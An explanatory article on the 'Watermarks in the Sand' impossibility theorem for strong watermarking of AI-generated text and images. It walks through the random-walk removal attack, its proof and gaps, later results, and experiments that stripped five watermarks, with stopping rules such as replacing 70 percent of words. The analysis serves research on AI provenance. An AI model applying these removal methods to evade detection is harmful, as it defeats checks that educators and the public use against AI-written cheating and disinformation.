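# "Watermarks in the Sand": the impossibility result for strong watermarking of generative models

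## What a watermark is and what the paper set out to rule out

A watermark for a generative model is a statistical signal that a developer plants in the model's output so that a detector can later identify the output as the model's. The output can be text, an image or a sound recording, and people should not notice the signal. Researchers took up the idea for language models in 2022 and 2023, when chatbots had begun to write passable student essays, phishing emails and fake news stories. Existing software tried to recognise machine writing without a watermark, but it made many mistakes.

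*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) sets out to show that a strong watermark, one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without a significant loss of quality, is impossible. The six authors, from Harvard, George Mason University and Sapienza University of Rome, prove this under stated assumptions and test the attack from their proof on existing watermarks for text and images.

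The preprint appeared in November 2023. Zhang and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and published the final version that year at ICML, another of the field's main conferences. The title changed from "Impossibility of Strong Watermarking for Generative Models" to "Impossibility of Strong Watermarking for Language Models". In the abstract of the ICML version, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the image results as preliminary, though the theorem covers both text and images.

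### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme that is easiest to follow. Researchers still study it, and *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) derives new formulas for it. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random.

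The watermark changes the model's scores for the next token before the model samples one. A function uses a secret key and the previous token, or the last few, to compute a seed for a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, each with half of the tokens in the simplest setting. The scheme adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token before the model turns scores into probabilities. It then uses a new seed, and therefore a new split, for the next step.

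With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by e², about 7.4. If the green tokens together had half of the probability before the bonus, they have about 88 percent after it. But when the model is nearly certain of the next token, the bonus changes almost nothing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a cruder version that bans red tokens outright. They point out its flaw with an example in which the model has to write something else after "Barack" because "Obama" is on the red list.

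The detector needs the key and the text but has no use for the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. Somebody who writes without knowing the key should hit green about half the time, so among T tokens one expects T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If the actual count is G, the z-score gives the surplus in standard deviations:

z = 2(G − T/2)/√T

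In a text of 200 tokens, chance would make about 100 green, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If 150 are green, the surplus of 50 gives z ≈ 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which for 200 tokens means at least 129 green ones. By the usual bell-curve approximation, unmarked text exceeds that threshold about 3 times in 100,000. The same share of green tokens gives a lower score in a shorter text. A text of 40 tokens that is three-quarters green has a z-score of only 3.2, so the detector doesn't flag it.

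In their own test, with a small model and texts of about 200 tokens, the marked texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector identified 98.4 percent of the marked texts. It mostly missed texts in which the model had few likely options for the next token, such as near-copies of memorised passages.

The figure of 3 in 100,000 is not fully reliable. It comes from an approximation, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports measured false positive rates consistently above the theoretical rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw at most one false positive in any run, but each run had only about 500 texts, far too few to check a rate that small.

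Zhang and colleagues attacked two image watermarks, Stable Signature and Invisible Watermark. In Stable Signature, the developer retrains the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it produces carries a fixed string of bits, which a separate program can read. Invisible Watermark writes its bits into the image's frequency components, where small changes are hard to see.

All of these methods need prompts that allow many good answers. If a prompt has exactly one correct answer in one correct format, as a set of linear equations may have, then a watermarked model, an unwatermarked model and a person must all give the same answer, and no detector can tell which of them wrote it. In slides on the paper, Zhang and colleagues contrast a request for research suggestions, which has many good answers, with the question of who is president of the United States. A watermark steers the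 model towards a small, key-dependent part of the good answers, so many good answers must lie outside it. The attack in the theorem also uses the fact that there are many good answers.

### Who can detect the mark, and what it has to survive

In a secret-key scheme, only someone who holds the key can run the detector, while in a public scheme anyone can. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) built a public scheme for language models, with a private key for embedding the watermark and a public key for detecting it. Public detection is convenient for a newspaper or a school, but it also lets an attacker test each attempt at removal until one succeeds.

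Zhang and colleagues target secret-key schemes because these are easier to defend. An attack that works without access to the detector works just as well for an attacker who has access. They also let the detector use the prompt as well as the output, which a real detector often couldn't, and let the developer use the model's inner workings to plant the watermark. These concessions to the defender strengthen the impossibility proof because it then rules out more schemes.

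The paper's impossibility result concerns strong watermarks, not weak ones. A weak watermark is only meant to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words or small shifts in each pixel. A strong watermark has to survive any change a computationally bounded attacker can make without significantly reducing the output's quality.

The green-list scheme offers the weak kind of guarantee. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each changed token can turn red, and it can also turn the next token red because it seeds that token's list. That makes at most 400 red tokens. The remaining 600 green tokens still give z ≈ 6.3, well above the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens. The guarantee does not cover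 an attacker who is willing to replace most of the text.

Zhang and colleagues do not dispute guarantees of this type, and they grant that weak watermarks have several uses. A developer can use them to keep AI-generated text out of the training data for later models, where nobody is trying to hide anything. They can also help trace the source of an exact copy of a text or picture. They make cheating and disinformation somewhat more expensive or inconvenient, which may be enough to stop an attacker who puts in little effort. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), summarizing their work in *Watermarking in the Sand*, nevertheless hold that most settings with a real adversary call for a strong watermark. In the talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Boaz Barak adds that people usually mean the strong kind when they use the word "watermark".

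An attacker can also defeat a watermark by forging it, so that text the model never wrote appears to be the model's. The impossibility theorem does not address forgery. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) works on that problem.

### Quality, false positives and successful removal

A proof about "a significant loss of quality" needs a definition of quality. Zhang and colleagues assume a quality function Q(x, y), which scores from 0 to 1 how well each output y answers the prompt x. The score must not depend on who or what wrote the output, so a student's essay and a model's essay go on the same scale. This is an idealisation, since two teachers will often disagree about an essay. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real attacker would have to use an approximate score and might lose a little quality as a result.

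The false-positive rate needs a more careful definition than one might expect. Take any prompt x and any output y, hold them fixed, and only then draw the key k at random. A scheme has false-positive rate ε_pos if

Pr[Detect_k(x, y) = 1] ≤ ε_pos

for every prompt and every output, where the probability runs over the choice of key and a 1 means that the detector flags the output. All of the chance is in the key. Nobody has to assume anything about how people write, and this is a real advantage over software that looks for a typical machine style. Such software can go wrong systematically for a whole group of writers, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that several detectors do so for people whose first language is not English.

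"Every output" is a strict condition. Suppose a text is one word repeated 200 times. In the green-list scheme with a one-token seed, every position after the first has the same preceding token and therefore the same green list. For half of all keys, the word is on that list, and the detector flags the text with a very high z-score. So the plain scheme has a false-positive rate of at least one half by this definition, however well it does on ordinary prose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noticed the problem with repeated phrases and suggested counting each sequence of tokens only once.

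The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the use. A teacher who checks 1,000 honest essays with a detector that has a 5 percent false-positive rate (a z-score threshold of about 1.645) will wrongly accuse about 50 students. At the nominal rate for a threshold of 4, the expected number is 0.03. But a low rate also helps the attacker. Any output chosen without information about the key will escape detection with probability at least 1 − ε_pos, so an attacker who can get from the marked output to one of that kind will very likely evade the detector.

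The attacker receives a prompt x and a marked output y, and returns a new output y′. The removal succeeds if the detector does not flag y′ and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y), meaning that the new output answers the prompt at least as well as the old one. Without the quality condition the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could remove the watermark by returning a blank page. An attacker breaks a scheme with probability ε if the removal succeeds with at least that probability for every model in the class under study and for every prompt.

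The attacker can send prompts to the watermarked model and run weaker models themselves, but has no unmarked model of similar ability. This restriction matters because, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues remark, someone with an equally good unmarked model has no reason to use the watermarked one.

### Why the attacker need not preserve the meaning

Earlier attacks on text watermarks mostly relied on paraphrase, in which a person or a second model rewords the text while trying to keep its meaning. Results were mixed, because paraphrases tend to leave some strings of words intact or make the writing worse. Zhang and colleagues let the meaning change and require only that the new text answer the prompt as well as the original did. For example, a student who has to hand in an essay can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a rewording of the one the model wrote.

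The authors think this is closer to what attackers want, and they seem to be right for their main examples. Someone who asks for a fake news story claiming that an event took place probably does not mind if the invented eyewitness's name changes. The authors also have a technical reason, which matters more for the theorem. When a prompt asks for a story, the model can choose the characters' names, what they look like and what happens to them, and a watermarking scheme can hide its signal in those choices.

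Suppose a scheme finds 40 details in a story, such as characters' names, and chooses each one from the half of the options that the key has coloured green. A perfect paraphrase changes every sentence but keeps all 40 details, so a detector that counts details instead of tokens still gets z ≈ 6.3. Such a watermark could survive an attacker who must keep the meaning, and a general impossibility theorem would then fail. Zhang and colleagues also consider prompts that dictate the names. The attacker cannot change those names, but the model could not choose them to hide a signal either.

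Because of this choice, the result does not cover users who need to keep the particular content the model generated. An author may be attached to a generated plot, or a company may already have printed a generated face on its packaging, and a different plot or face of equal quality would not do. These users also cannot get around the problem by writing a new prompt that lists the details they want to keep. The key influenced those details, so the new prompt would carry information about the key, whereas the false-positive guarantee applies only to prompts and outputs fixed independently of the key.

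## The theorem, its proof and its assumptions

The attack in Zhang and colleagues' proof is a random walk. The attacker makes a small random change to the watermarked output, keeps the change if the result is still good enough, and repeats. This requires two tools, which the paper calls oracles because the proof assumes they exist without specifying how they work. The quality oracle returns the score Q(x, y) for any prompt and output. The perturbation oracle returns a randomly changed version of an output. For any starting output, the new version must be at least as good with probability at least ε_pert. In practice, this oracle might blank out a few words and let a small language model fill the gap.

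The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Ask the quality oracle for q₀, the score of the watermarked output y, and make y the current output.
2. Ask the perturbation oracle for a changed version of the current output.
3. If the changed version scores at least q₀, make it the current output and count one accepted step. Otherwise keep the current output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of proposals.
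5. Return the current output if there were enough accepted steps, and otherwise report failure.

The threshold stays at q₀ throughout, so an output that has improved may get worse again as long as it does not fall below the starting level. The attacker has to know how many steps are enough, but not which scheme the developer used.

### What the theorem promises

The possible outputs form a graph, with an arrow from one output to another wherever the perturbation oracle could turn the first into the second. The theorem assumes that once all outputs scoring below some threshold q are removed, the graph is irreducible, meaning that a walk along the arrows can get from any remaining output to any other. It also assumes that the walk is aperiodic, which rules out a fixed cycle such as alternating between two halves of the outputs. Under these two conditions, the walk's distribution over outputs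 converges to a single stationary distribution, wherever the walk starts. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walk's distribution is within a small distance ε_dist of the stationary one.

The full version of the result, Theorem 6 in the paper's appendix, states that the attack succeeds with probability at least

(1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × Pr[enough accepted steps].

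The number v sets how much of the quality range the assumptions must cover. They must hold for every threshold from q_min to 1, where q_min is the v-th percentile of quality among watermarked outputs (the lowest such percentile over all models and prompts). The first factor is the chance that the attacker's starting output has quality of at least q_min. The second allows for the detector's false positives, the third for imperfect mixing, and the last for the chance that the attacker rejects too many proposals.

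Theorem 2, the simpler version in the body of the paper, is the case v = 50. With a false-positive rate of 10 percent and negligible losses from the last two factors, it guarantees success with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Most of the shortfall comes from outputs of below-median quality, which this version does not cover. With v = 5 and a loss of 1 percent in each of the other three factors, the guarantee rises to 0.95 × 0.99³, or about 0.92. This requires a stronger assumption, because the conditions on the walk must also hold at lower thresholds.

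Rejected proposals add only modestly to the attacker's work. Suppose the attacker needs 200 accepted steps and the perturbation oracle preserves quality half of the time (ε_pert = 0.5). With 400 proposals, the attacker would fall short in almost half of all runs, but 460 would be enough in more than 99 percent of them. In general, the number of proposals needed is roughly the number of accepted steps divided by ε_pert.

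The number of steps the attack needs depends on the walk's mixing time, which enters the theorem as a parameter. Zhang and colleagues never bound it for real text or images. If the mixing time were 10³⁰ steps, the theorem would still be true, but the attack would be useless. They relate the mixing time to the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix, but that matrix has a row for every acceptable output. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, call computing its eigenvalues infeasible and report evidence that mixing is slow for text. So when Zhang and colleagues call their attacker efficient, they are assuming that the walk mixes fast.

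### The proof

With probability at least 1 − v/100, the watermarked output has quality q₀ ≥ q_min, so the assumptions apply at the threshold the attacker uses. The number of accepted steps is at least the number of heads in repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε_pert, which gives the last factor in the formula.

The accepted steps form a random walk on the outputs that score at least q₀. After more accepted steps than the mixing time, the walk's position is nearly independent of its starting point. This removes any influence the key had through the choice of y, wherever the scheme embedded its signal.

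The proof must still show that the stationary distribution does not depend on the key either. Zhang and colleagues argue that the perturbation oracle determines this distribution, and that the oracle existed before the developer drew the key. The final output can therefore be treated as if it had been fixed in advance. The detector flags any such output with probability at most ε_pos, so the average over many of them is also at most ε_pos. The final output also scores at least q₀, because the attacker rejected everything that scored less. Multiplying the probabilities gives the theorem.

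### An illustration with 200 bits

A toy example, which is not in the paper, shows how the walk gradually removes a watermark. Each output is a string of 200 bits, and all strings have the same quality, so the attacker accepts every proposal. The key is a random 200-bit string, and the detector counts the positions where the output and key agree. The watermarked output agrees with the key in 150 positions, which gives z ≈ 7.1, as in the green-list example with 150 green tokens out of 200. At each step, the attacker picks a position at random and redraws its bit with a fair coin toss.

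A position that the attacker has redrawn agrees with the key half the time, so only the untouched positions still carry the signal. After t steps the expected share of untouched positions is (1 − 1/200)ᵗ, and the expected z-score is 7.1 times that share. It falls below 4, the threshold of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, after about 114 steps. It reaches 1.645, the threshold for a 5 percent false-positive rate, after about 291 steps, when 23 percent of the positions are still untouched.

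At that point a detector with a threshold of 1.645 still flags about half of the outputs, because the average score is at the threshold. A detector with a threshold of 4 flags fewer than 1 in 100. Yet the walk is far from mixed, which would take about 530 steps by the standard estimate for this kind of walk, half of 200 × ln 200. Mixing is therefore sufficient but not necessary for removal, and evidence that a walk has not mixed does not show that the watermark remains.

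The toy case is easier to attack than real text because it has two properties that real text lacks: all strings are equally good, and the attacker can change each bit without regard to the others.

### A gap in the independence step

The argument that the final distribution does not depend on the key is incomplete. It is correct for any fixed threshold, but the attacker's threshold is q₀, the quality of the watermarked output, and the model used the key to produce that output. If the key affects quality, it also affects which stationary distribution the walk converges to.

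An artificial scheme shows that this can matter. Let there be ten levels of quality and let the key k be a random number from 1 to 10. The watermarked model always answers at level k, and the detector flags exactly the outputs of level k. Any fixed output belongs to one level, so the false-positive rate is 10 percent. Suppose that each level contains a thousand times as many outputs as all the levels above it together. Half of the time the perturbation oracle picks at random among outputs at least as good as the current one, and otherwise it picks an output one level down. (At the lowest level it always does the former.)

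This scheme meets every condition of Theorem 6, even for v = 0, so the attack should succeed about 90 percent of the time, but it almost always fails. The walk starts at level k and cannot go lower, because the attacker rejects anything worse than the starting output. It moves up only about once in a thousand accepted steps, and soon drops back. More than 99 percent of the time, the walk ends at level k, where the detector flags the output.

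No developer would build such a scheme, but a theorem about all schemes has to cover it. The proof holds if one also assumes that quality carries no information about the key. Fixing the threshold before seeing the watermarked output would also restore independence, though the attacker might then end up with an output worse than the original.

A weaker condition is often enough. Suppose that quality takes only L different values, and that for each value one output is drawn from the corresponding stationary distribution before the key is drawn. The detector flags at least one of these L outputs with probability at most L × ε_pos, and the attacker's final output is distributed almost exactly like one of them. With 100 levels and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the key's influence on quality can therefore make the attack fail at most 1 percent of the time. An attacker can round the scores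 to keep L small, though this slightly reduces quality. In the artificial scheme L × ε_pos equals 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The gap looks repairable for detectors with very low false-positive rates, but the theorem as stated needs the extra condition.

### Are good outputs connected?

Irreducibility is harder to defend. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a story prompt with two excellent answers, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*. To get from one to the other, the walk would have to pass through a chain of texts that mix the two, all of them above the quality threshold. Many of these mixtures would be incoherent, so there may be no route between the good answers that avoids bad text. They also point out that people pass through plenty of half-finished sentences when they write a story.

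The theorem could not cover every scheme if the good answers to a prompt formed islands that the walk cannot leave. Suppose there are 1,000 islands and the key selects 50 of them. The model writes only answers from the selected islands, and the detector flags every answer on them, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The walk never removes this watermark, however long it runs, because it stays on the island where it started.

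The objection is weaker for a scheme that hides its signal in the choice of words. The attacker only has to reach a retelling of *Star Wars* in sufficiently different words, not turn it into *The Lord of the Rings*, and one island may contain many such retellings. So irreducibility, like mixing, is a stronger assumption than an attack on a particular scheme would need.

Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest two repairs. The attacker could allow brief dips in quality, as long as quality returns above the threshold. This would connect some of the islands, but it changes the algorithm, and the proof would need a new argument that the walk recovers often enough. Or the attacker could make larger edits that use more of the context and can jump from one island to another. But larger edits require a more capable editing model. If that model can turn one excellent story into a quite different one,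 it can perhaps write an excellent story itself, in which case the attacker would not need the watermarked model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking also needs many good outputs, so they expect the assumption to hold wherever watermarking is feasible. They note that the perturbation oracle can fail often, as long as it preserves quality with some fixed probability. Some good outputs may be cut off from the rest only because the model would almost never produce them. They say that weighting outputs by their probability under the model would handle these cases without changing the argument.

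This defence shows that there must be many good outputs, but not that small edits connect them. A model writes each answer from scratch, so it can produce good outputs that an attacker moving from one answer to the next may be unable to reach. Even when the outputs are connected, the walk can be slow. Suppose two clusters of a trillion good texts each are joined only by an edit between one text in each. The whole is irreducible, but a walk that wanders evenly through one cluster would typically need on the order of a trillion steps to find the crossing. Whether real outputs are well connected is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by prompt.

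Zhang and colleagues also offer a thought experiment, adapted from a 1985 result by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, in which the attacker needs no random walk. Suppose a prompt has N good answers. The attacker adds the condition that a hash function, which turns each answer into a random-looking number between 1 and 2²⁵⁶, must give a value below 2²⁵⁶/N. On average, one good answer meets this condition. When exactly one does, which happens about 37 percent of the time for large N, a model that obeys the prompt must give that answer and so cannot embed a watermark in its choice. The attacker can find N by trial and vary the hash function until the prompt works. The models of November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions, and Zhang and colleagues present the idea only as a reason to expect that more capable models will favour the attacker.

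### Later results on narrower guarantees

Two later papers prove what a watermark can and cannot withstand when the attacker can make only certain kinds of changes. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of its five authors with the original impossibility paper, treats the output as a string over an alphabet of q symbols. It calls a scheme sound if its false-positive rate is negligible, and robust if the detector still flags a marked string after an attacker has changed a given fraction of its symbols, each independently of the others. No scheme can be both once that fraction exceeds 1 − 1/q (one half for bits) by any fixed margin.

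The proof replaces every symbol with a random one. On average this changes a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols, since a random draw sometimes returns the old symbol. The result is a uniformly random string that is independent of the key. Soundness requires the detector not to flag this string, but robustness requires the detector to flag it, which is a contradiction. Allowing a higher false-positive rate does not help much, because a detector that may flag a fixed string half of the time must still miss about half of the strings corrupted in this way.

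This argument needs no oracles and no mixing, but it doesn't require the attacker to preserve quality. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is 99.998 percent of the tokens, and replacing that many at random turns an essay into gibberish. The result therefore does not replace the theorem on strong watermarks. Francati and colleagues also show that the limit is tight, with a code that survives any smaller rate of independent changes. This guarantee is for a weak watermark and does not contradict the impossibility theorem, whose attacker may change as many symbols as the walk requires. In the 200-bit illustration, a fully mixed walk changes about half of the bits, which is the limit for bits.

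*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) proves a positive result for images. A diffusion model turns a vector of random numbers, the starting latent, into a picture. The scheme hides the watermark in the signs of these numbers and then applies secret rotations, one of them new for each picture. The detector works back from the picture to an approximate latent and undoes the rotations. The attacker sees many marked latents and may send the detector one large batch of queries, but only before receiving the target. The attacker must then remove the mark by adding a perturbation of limited length to the target's latent.

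Lee and Chang define security by comparing the attacker with someone who adds random noise √2 times as long as the attacker's perturbation, rather than by whether the watermark survives. They prove that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than this noise. The factor of √2 arises because an attacker may learn which half of the dimensions carries one part of the signal, but not the directions within that half. Concentrating the whole perturbation in that half has the same effect on that part of the signal as spreading noise √2 times as long over all dimensions. The guarantee depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, and enough noise still removes the watermark.

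This attacker is stronger than the one in the impossibility theorem in one respect, because it can query the detector. But the bound on the perturbation rules out the random-walk attack, which may repaint the picture piece by piece until its latent is far from the original. Lee and Chang's proof also does not cover attacks that exploit errors in the step from picture to latent, which they examine only by experiment, or attacks that choose each detector query based on the previous answers. They expect that an attacker with enough queries of this second kind could probably recover the fixed secret rotation.

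## The authors' experiments on text and image watermarks

The theorem assumes that both oracles exist, so Zhang and colleagues built rough versions from models available in 2023 and used them to run the random walk on real watermarks. They present this as a proof of concept. Edelman and colleagues write that the attack "does not work perfectly or very efficiently". Zhang and colleagues tested only text in the first version of the paper and added the image experiments later.

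### How the text attack worked

Zhang and colleagues generated the watermarked texts with Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of a news article from C4, a large collection of web pages, and the model usually continued it for 200 tokens. For their main tests, they used the base version, which only continues a text. They had also tried the chat version, but the watermarks often weren't successfully embedded in its answers, probably because those answers vary less.

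The authors attacked three text watermarks that had public code. KGW is the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Unigram, by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, uses one green list for the whole text, so changing a token cannot affect whether the next one is green. EXP, by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses the key to choose tokens so that, averaged over all keys, the model's output probabilities stay the same. Its detector measures how closely the text aligns with the key.

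The perturbation oracle was T5-XL, a weaker model from Google that fills gaps in text. At each step the attack blanked out a short run of words, typically six, and T5 wrote a replacement. T5 was trained on C4, the dataset the news articles came from, so the text was similar to its training data.

Two models together served as the quality oracle. A reward model compared each new version with the original watermarked text. If the new version passed, GPT-3.5 checked it for faults that the reward model tended to miss, such as repetition, wrong punctuation and irrelevant phrases. This combined check was more lenient than the theorem's. Zhang and colleagues counted nearly equal scores as a tie and rejected a new version only if it lost both of two comparisons. They also let the walk undo its last step after too many failed proposals in a row, which the walk in the proof never does.

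GPT-4 judged the final texts and took no part in the attack. This matters because a walk that keeps whatever its quality oracle approves can drift towards texts that the oracle overrates. GPT-4 compared each attacked text with the original on a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse". A comparison scored +1 if GPT-4 found the attacked text much better, −1 if it found the original much better, and 0 otherwise.

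### What happened to the watermarks

The table gives the averages before and after the attack. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high on the detector's test.

| Watermark | z-score | p-value | GPT-4 score (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 → 1.63 | 0.002 → 0.187 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 → 1.46 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ → 0.208 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 → 0.75 | below 0.0002 → 0.312 | −0.068 |

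After the attack, all three average z-scores were below the 5 percent threshold of 1.645. They were also far below the detectors' own thresholds, which Zhang and colleagues set at 4 for KGW and 6 for Unigram.

The attack left some of the signal in place. The attacked texts had average p-values between 0.19 and 0.31, while unmarked texts would average about 0.5. The KGW results must also have varied a lot from text to text. If every attacked text had scored 1.63, each would have had a p-value of about 0.05, but the average was 0.187. So some texts scored far below 1.63 and others well above it, and a detector with a threshold of 1.645 would still have detected the higher-scoring ones.

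The GPT-4 scores are a coarse measure, so they are less reassuring than they look. A score of −0.088 means strong preferences for the original outnumbered strong preferences for the attacked text by about 9 per 100 comparisons. Slight preferences count as 0, so if GPT-4 had found every attacked text slightly worse, the average would have been 0.

GPT-4 also tends to prefer whichever text comes first. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders, which cancels the bias on average. But a judge that always strongly preferred the first text would also average 0, however bad the attacked text was. Zhang and colleagues found the bias substantial for responses longer than 200 tokens, which was one reason they relied on a reward model during the attack.

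The quality scores also cover only texts that the authors count as successfully attacked, and no human readers compared the texts. In the talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak says the loss of quality was relatively low but not zero. The data support the claim that the attacks did no gross damage, but they can't rule out a small, consistent decline.

### One text followed through 50 steps

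Zhang and colleagues print one text, a continuation of a news article about the American football player Hakeem Butler, at every fifth accepted step. The KGW detector gave the original a z-score of 7.34. The score fell to 5.35 after 5 accepted steps, 4.59 after 10, 2.78 after 15 and 1.66 after 20. It was below 1.645 at every checkpoint from step 25 onwards and ended at 0.52. GPT-4's score was 0 throughout.

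In the original text, Butler travels to Indianapolis by bus from the middle of Iowa. After 10 steps he drives from Iowa City down Interstate 35, after 20 he starts from Sioux City, and after 40 he comes from Marshalltown on Highway 30. His quoted words change from "I'm not a benchwarmer" to "I always stand out". The paper's definition of success allows such changes in content.

The example also shows that a score of 0 does not rule out a loss of quality. Interstate 35 runs from Minnesota to Texas and does not pass near Indianapolis. The text after 50 steps contains "Butler, though, is different. He is different" and says that he "decided to come to this week". Many editors would prefer the original, but perhaps not strongly enough to change the score.

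After 50 steps the text is still recognisably the same article. It portrays Butler as an outsider, begins many sentences with "He is the kid who", and ends with him speaking his mind. The walk had removed the watermark, but the text still depended heavily on the original. So the example supports the practical claim that small edits can remove this kind of watermark, but it is not evidence for the theorem's assumption that the walk mixes fast.

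Zhang and colleagues also plotted the attack's average course over 30 steps for 12 randomly chosen prompts. The z-score fell steadily while GPT-4's score fluctuated around 0. Twelve texts are enough to show such a large fall in the z-score, but too few to reveal quality losses as small as those in the table.

In a separate test on the chat model, Zhang and colleagues varied text length from about 400 to 800 tokens. The z-scores of the unattacked texts rose with length, as expected, while those of the attacked texts levelled off. They conclude that the attack also works on essay-length texts.

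### Could T5 have written the texts itself?

The attack would be pointless if T5 could write as well as Llama. To check, Zhang and colleagues had T5 alone continue 40 of the news openings, piece by piece, until its text was as long as Llama's. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked Llama text in all 40 cases, whichever text came first.

This supports an important part of the argument, that the attacker can use a much weaker model than the one under attack. It also shows that GPT-4 can recognise a large difference in quality despite its bias toward the first text.

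Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality oracle was crucial to the attack's success, but their control doesn't isolate its effect. T5 wrote the control texts from scratch, whereas in the attack it edited a good text by Llama a few words at a time. The better result could therefore come from the quality checks, the good starting point or both. A more direct control would have let T5 make the same number of edits to Llama's text without quality checks. The text would probably deteriorate as T5's mistakes accumulated, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

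### The image test

For images, Zhang and colleagues attacked Stable Signature and Invisible Watermark, which is the default watermark of the Stable Diffusion image generators. They generated 200 pictures and kept those in which the detector found the mark with a p-value of at most 0.001. They kept all the pictures with Stable Signature but only 141 with Invisible Watermark.

At each step, Stable Diffusion 2, an older model, repainted a small square at a random position. A reward model trained on people's choices between pictures determined whether to keep the change. The walk ran for 100 accepted steps. If each square covered 2 percent of the picture's area, 100 random squares would leave about 13 percent untouched.

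The average p-value rose from 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark. The CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, fell only slightly, from 33.91 to 33.40 and from 35.64 to 35.51 respectively. GPT-4, which again compared the results with the originals, gave average scores of −0.088 for Stable Signature and −0.138 for Invisible Watermark, the worst score in all the experiments.

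The result for Stable Signature is weaker than it looks, because an average p-value just above 0.05 does not show that the detector missed most of the pictures. If the attack had removed the mark completely from 12 percent of the pictures, giving them an average p-value of 0.5, and had left it intact in the rest, the overall average would be 0.06, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues report. The true distribution may be much more favourable to the attack.

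Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary for a different reason. Stable Diffusion 2 is only slightly weaker than the watermarked models, so an attacker who has it would hardly need them. The paper reports no image counterpart to the T5 control, so the test doesn't show how much of the final quality came from the watermarked picture and how much from the repainting.

### When to stop, and which texts to count

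In some of the text runs, Zhang and colleagues scored every intermediate version with the detector and stopped when the z-score fell below 1.645. They call this practical for users who roughly know the detector's threshold. But computing the score also requires the secret key, which the attacker in the paper does not have. The authors also chose a number of steps large enough to push the average p-value above 0.05, which again relies on the detector's results.

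For attackers who know nothing about the detector, Zhang and colleagues offer another rule, which is to stop once 70 percent of the words have changed in texts of about 500 tokens, or 80 percent in texts of 600. By a rough calculation, this should often be enough to evade detection. If the replaced words carry no signal and the others keep theirs, replacing 70 percent of the words cuts the z-score by 70 percent. A score of 8 would fall to 2.4, which is below the usual thresholds for KGW and Unigram but still above 1.645. They do not report separate results for the two rules.

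An attacker without the key can also run the attack for longer. In the Butler example, an attacker who stopped at step 25 or any later checkpoint would have ended below 1.645. But extra steps take more computation and give the text more chances to deteriorate, so the reported quality scores may be somewhat better than such an attacker would achieve.

The choice of texts also favoured the attack. Zhang and colleagues left out low-quality watermarked texts, such as very repetitive ones, because T5 tends to continue the repetition and the results then fail the quality check. The averages therefore cover only the better texts from a small 2023 model. The authors argue that more capable models should not produce such low-quality texts. The exclusion also fits the theorem, which does not cover starting outputs below its quality cutoff.

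The authors defend their design mainly by saying that they aimed for generality over efficiency. An attack tailored to one scheme could be faster, but theirs needs no knowledge of how a scheme works, and they say they did little tuning. A more patient attacker could also pay for a better quality oracle. The authors imagine a student who has a week to hand in one assignment and spends hundreds of dollars on having GPT-4 check the changes.

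The experiments only partly support the claim that the attack is general. The same procedure weakened five different watermarks, which is good evidence that it does not depend on a flaw in any one of them. But all three text watermarks hide their signal in the choice of individual tokens, which is what T5 rewrites. Zhang and colleagues did not test a watermark that hides its signal in a text's content. The theorem also covers such watermarks, and removing them could take larger changes than swapping a few words at a time.

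## Independent tests, later attacks and the paper's reception

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the random-walk attack independently and presented the results in July 2025 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. By their count, the attack removed the watermark in 26.1 percent of cases on average. After human readers checked the quality of the attacked texts, the figure fell to 10.5 percent. They conclude that watermarks are far more robust than the theory suggests. But different definitions of success account for much of the gap between these figures and the original results.

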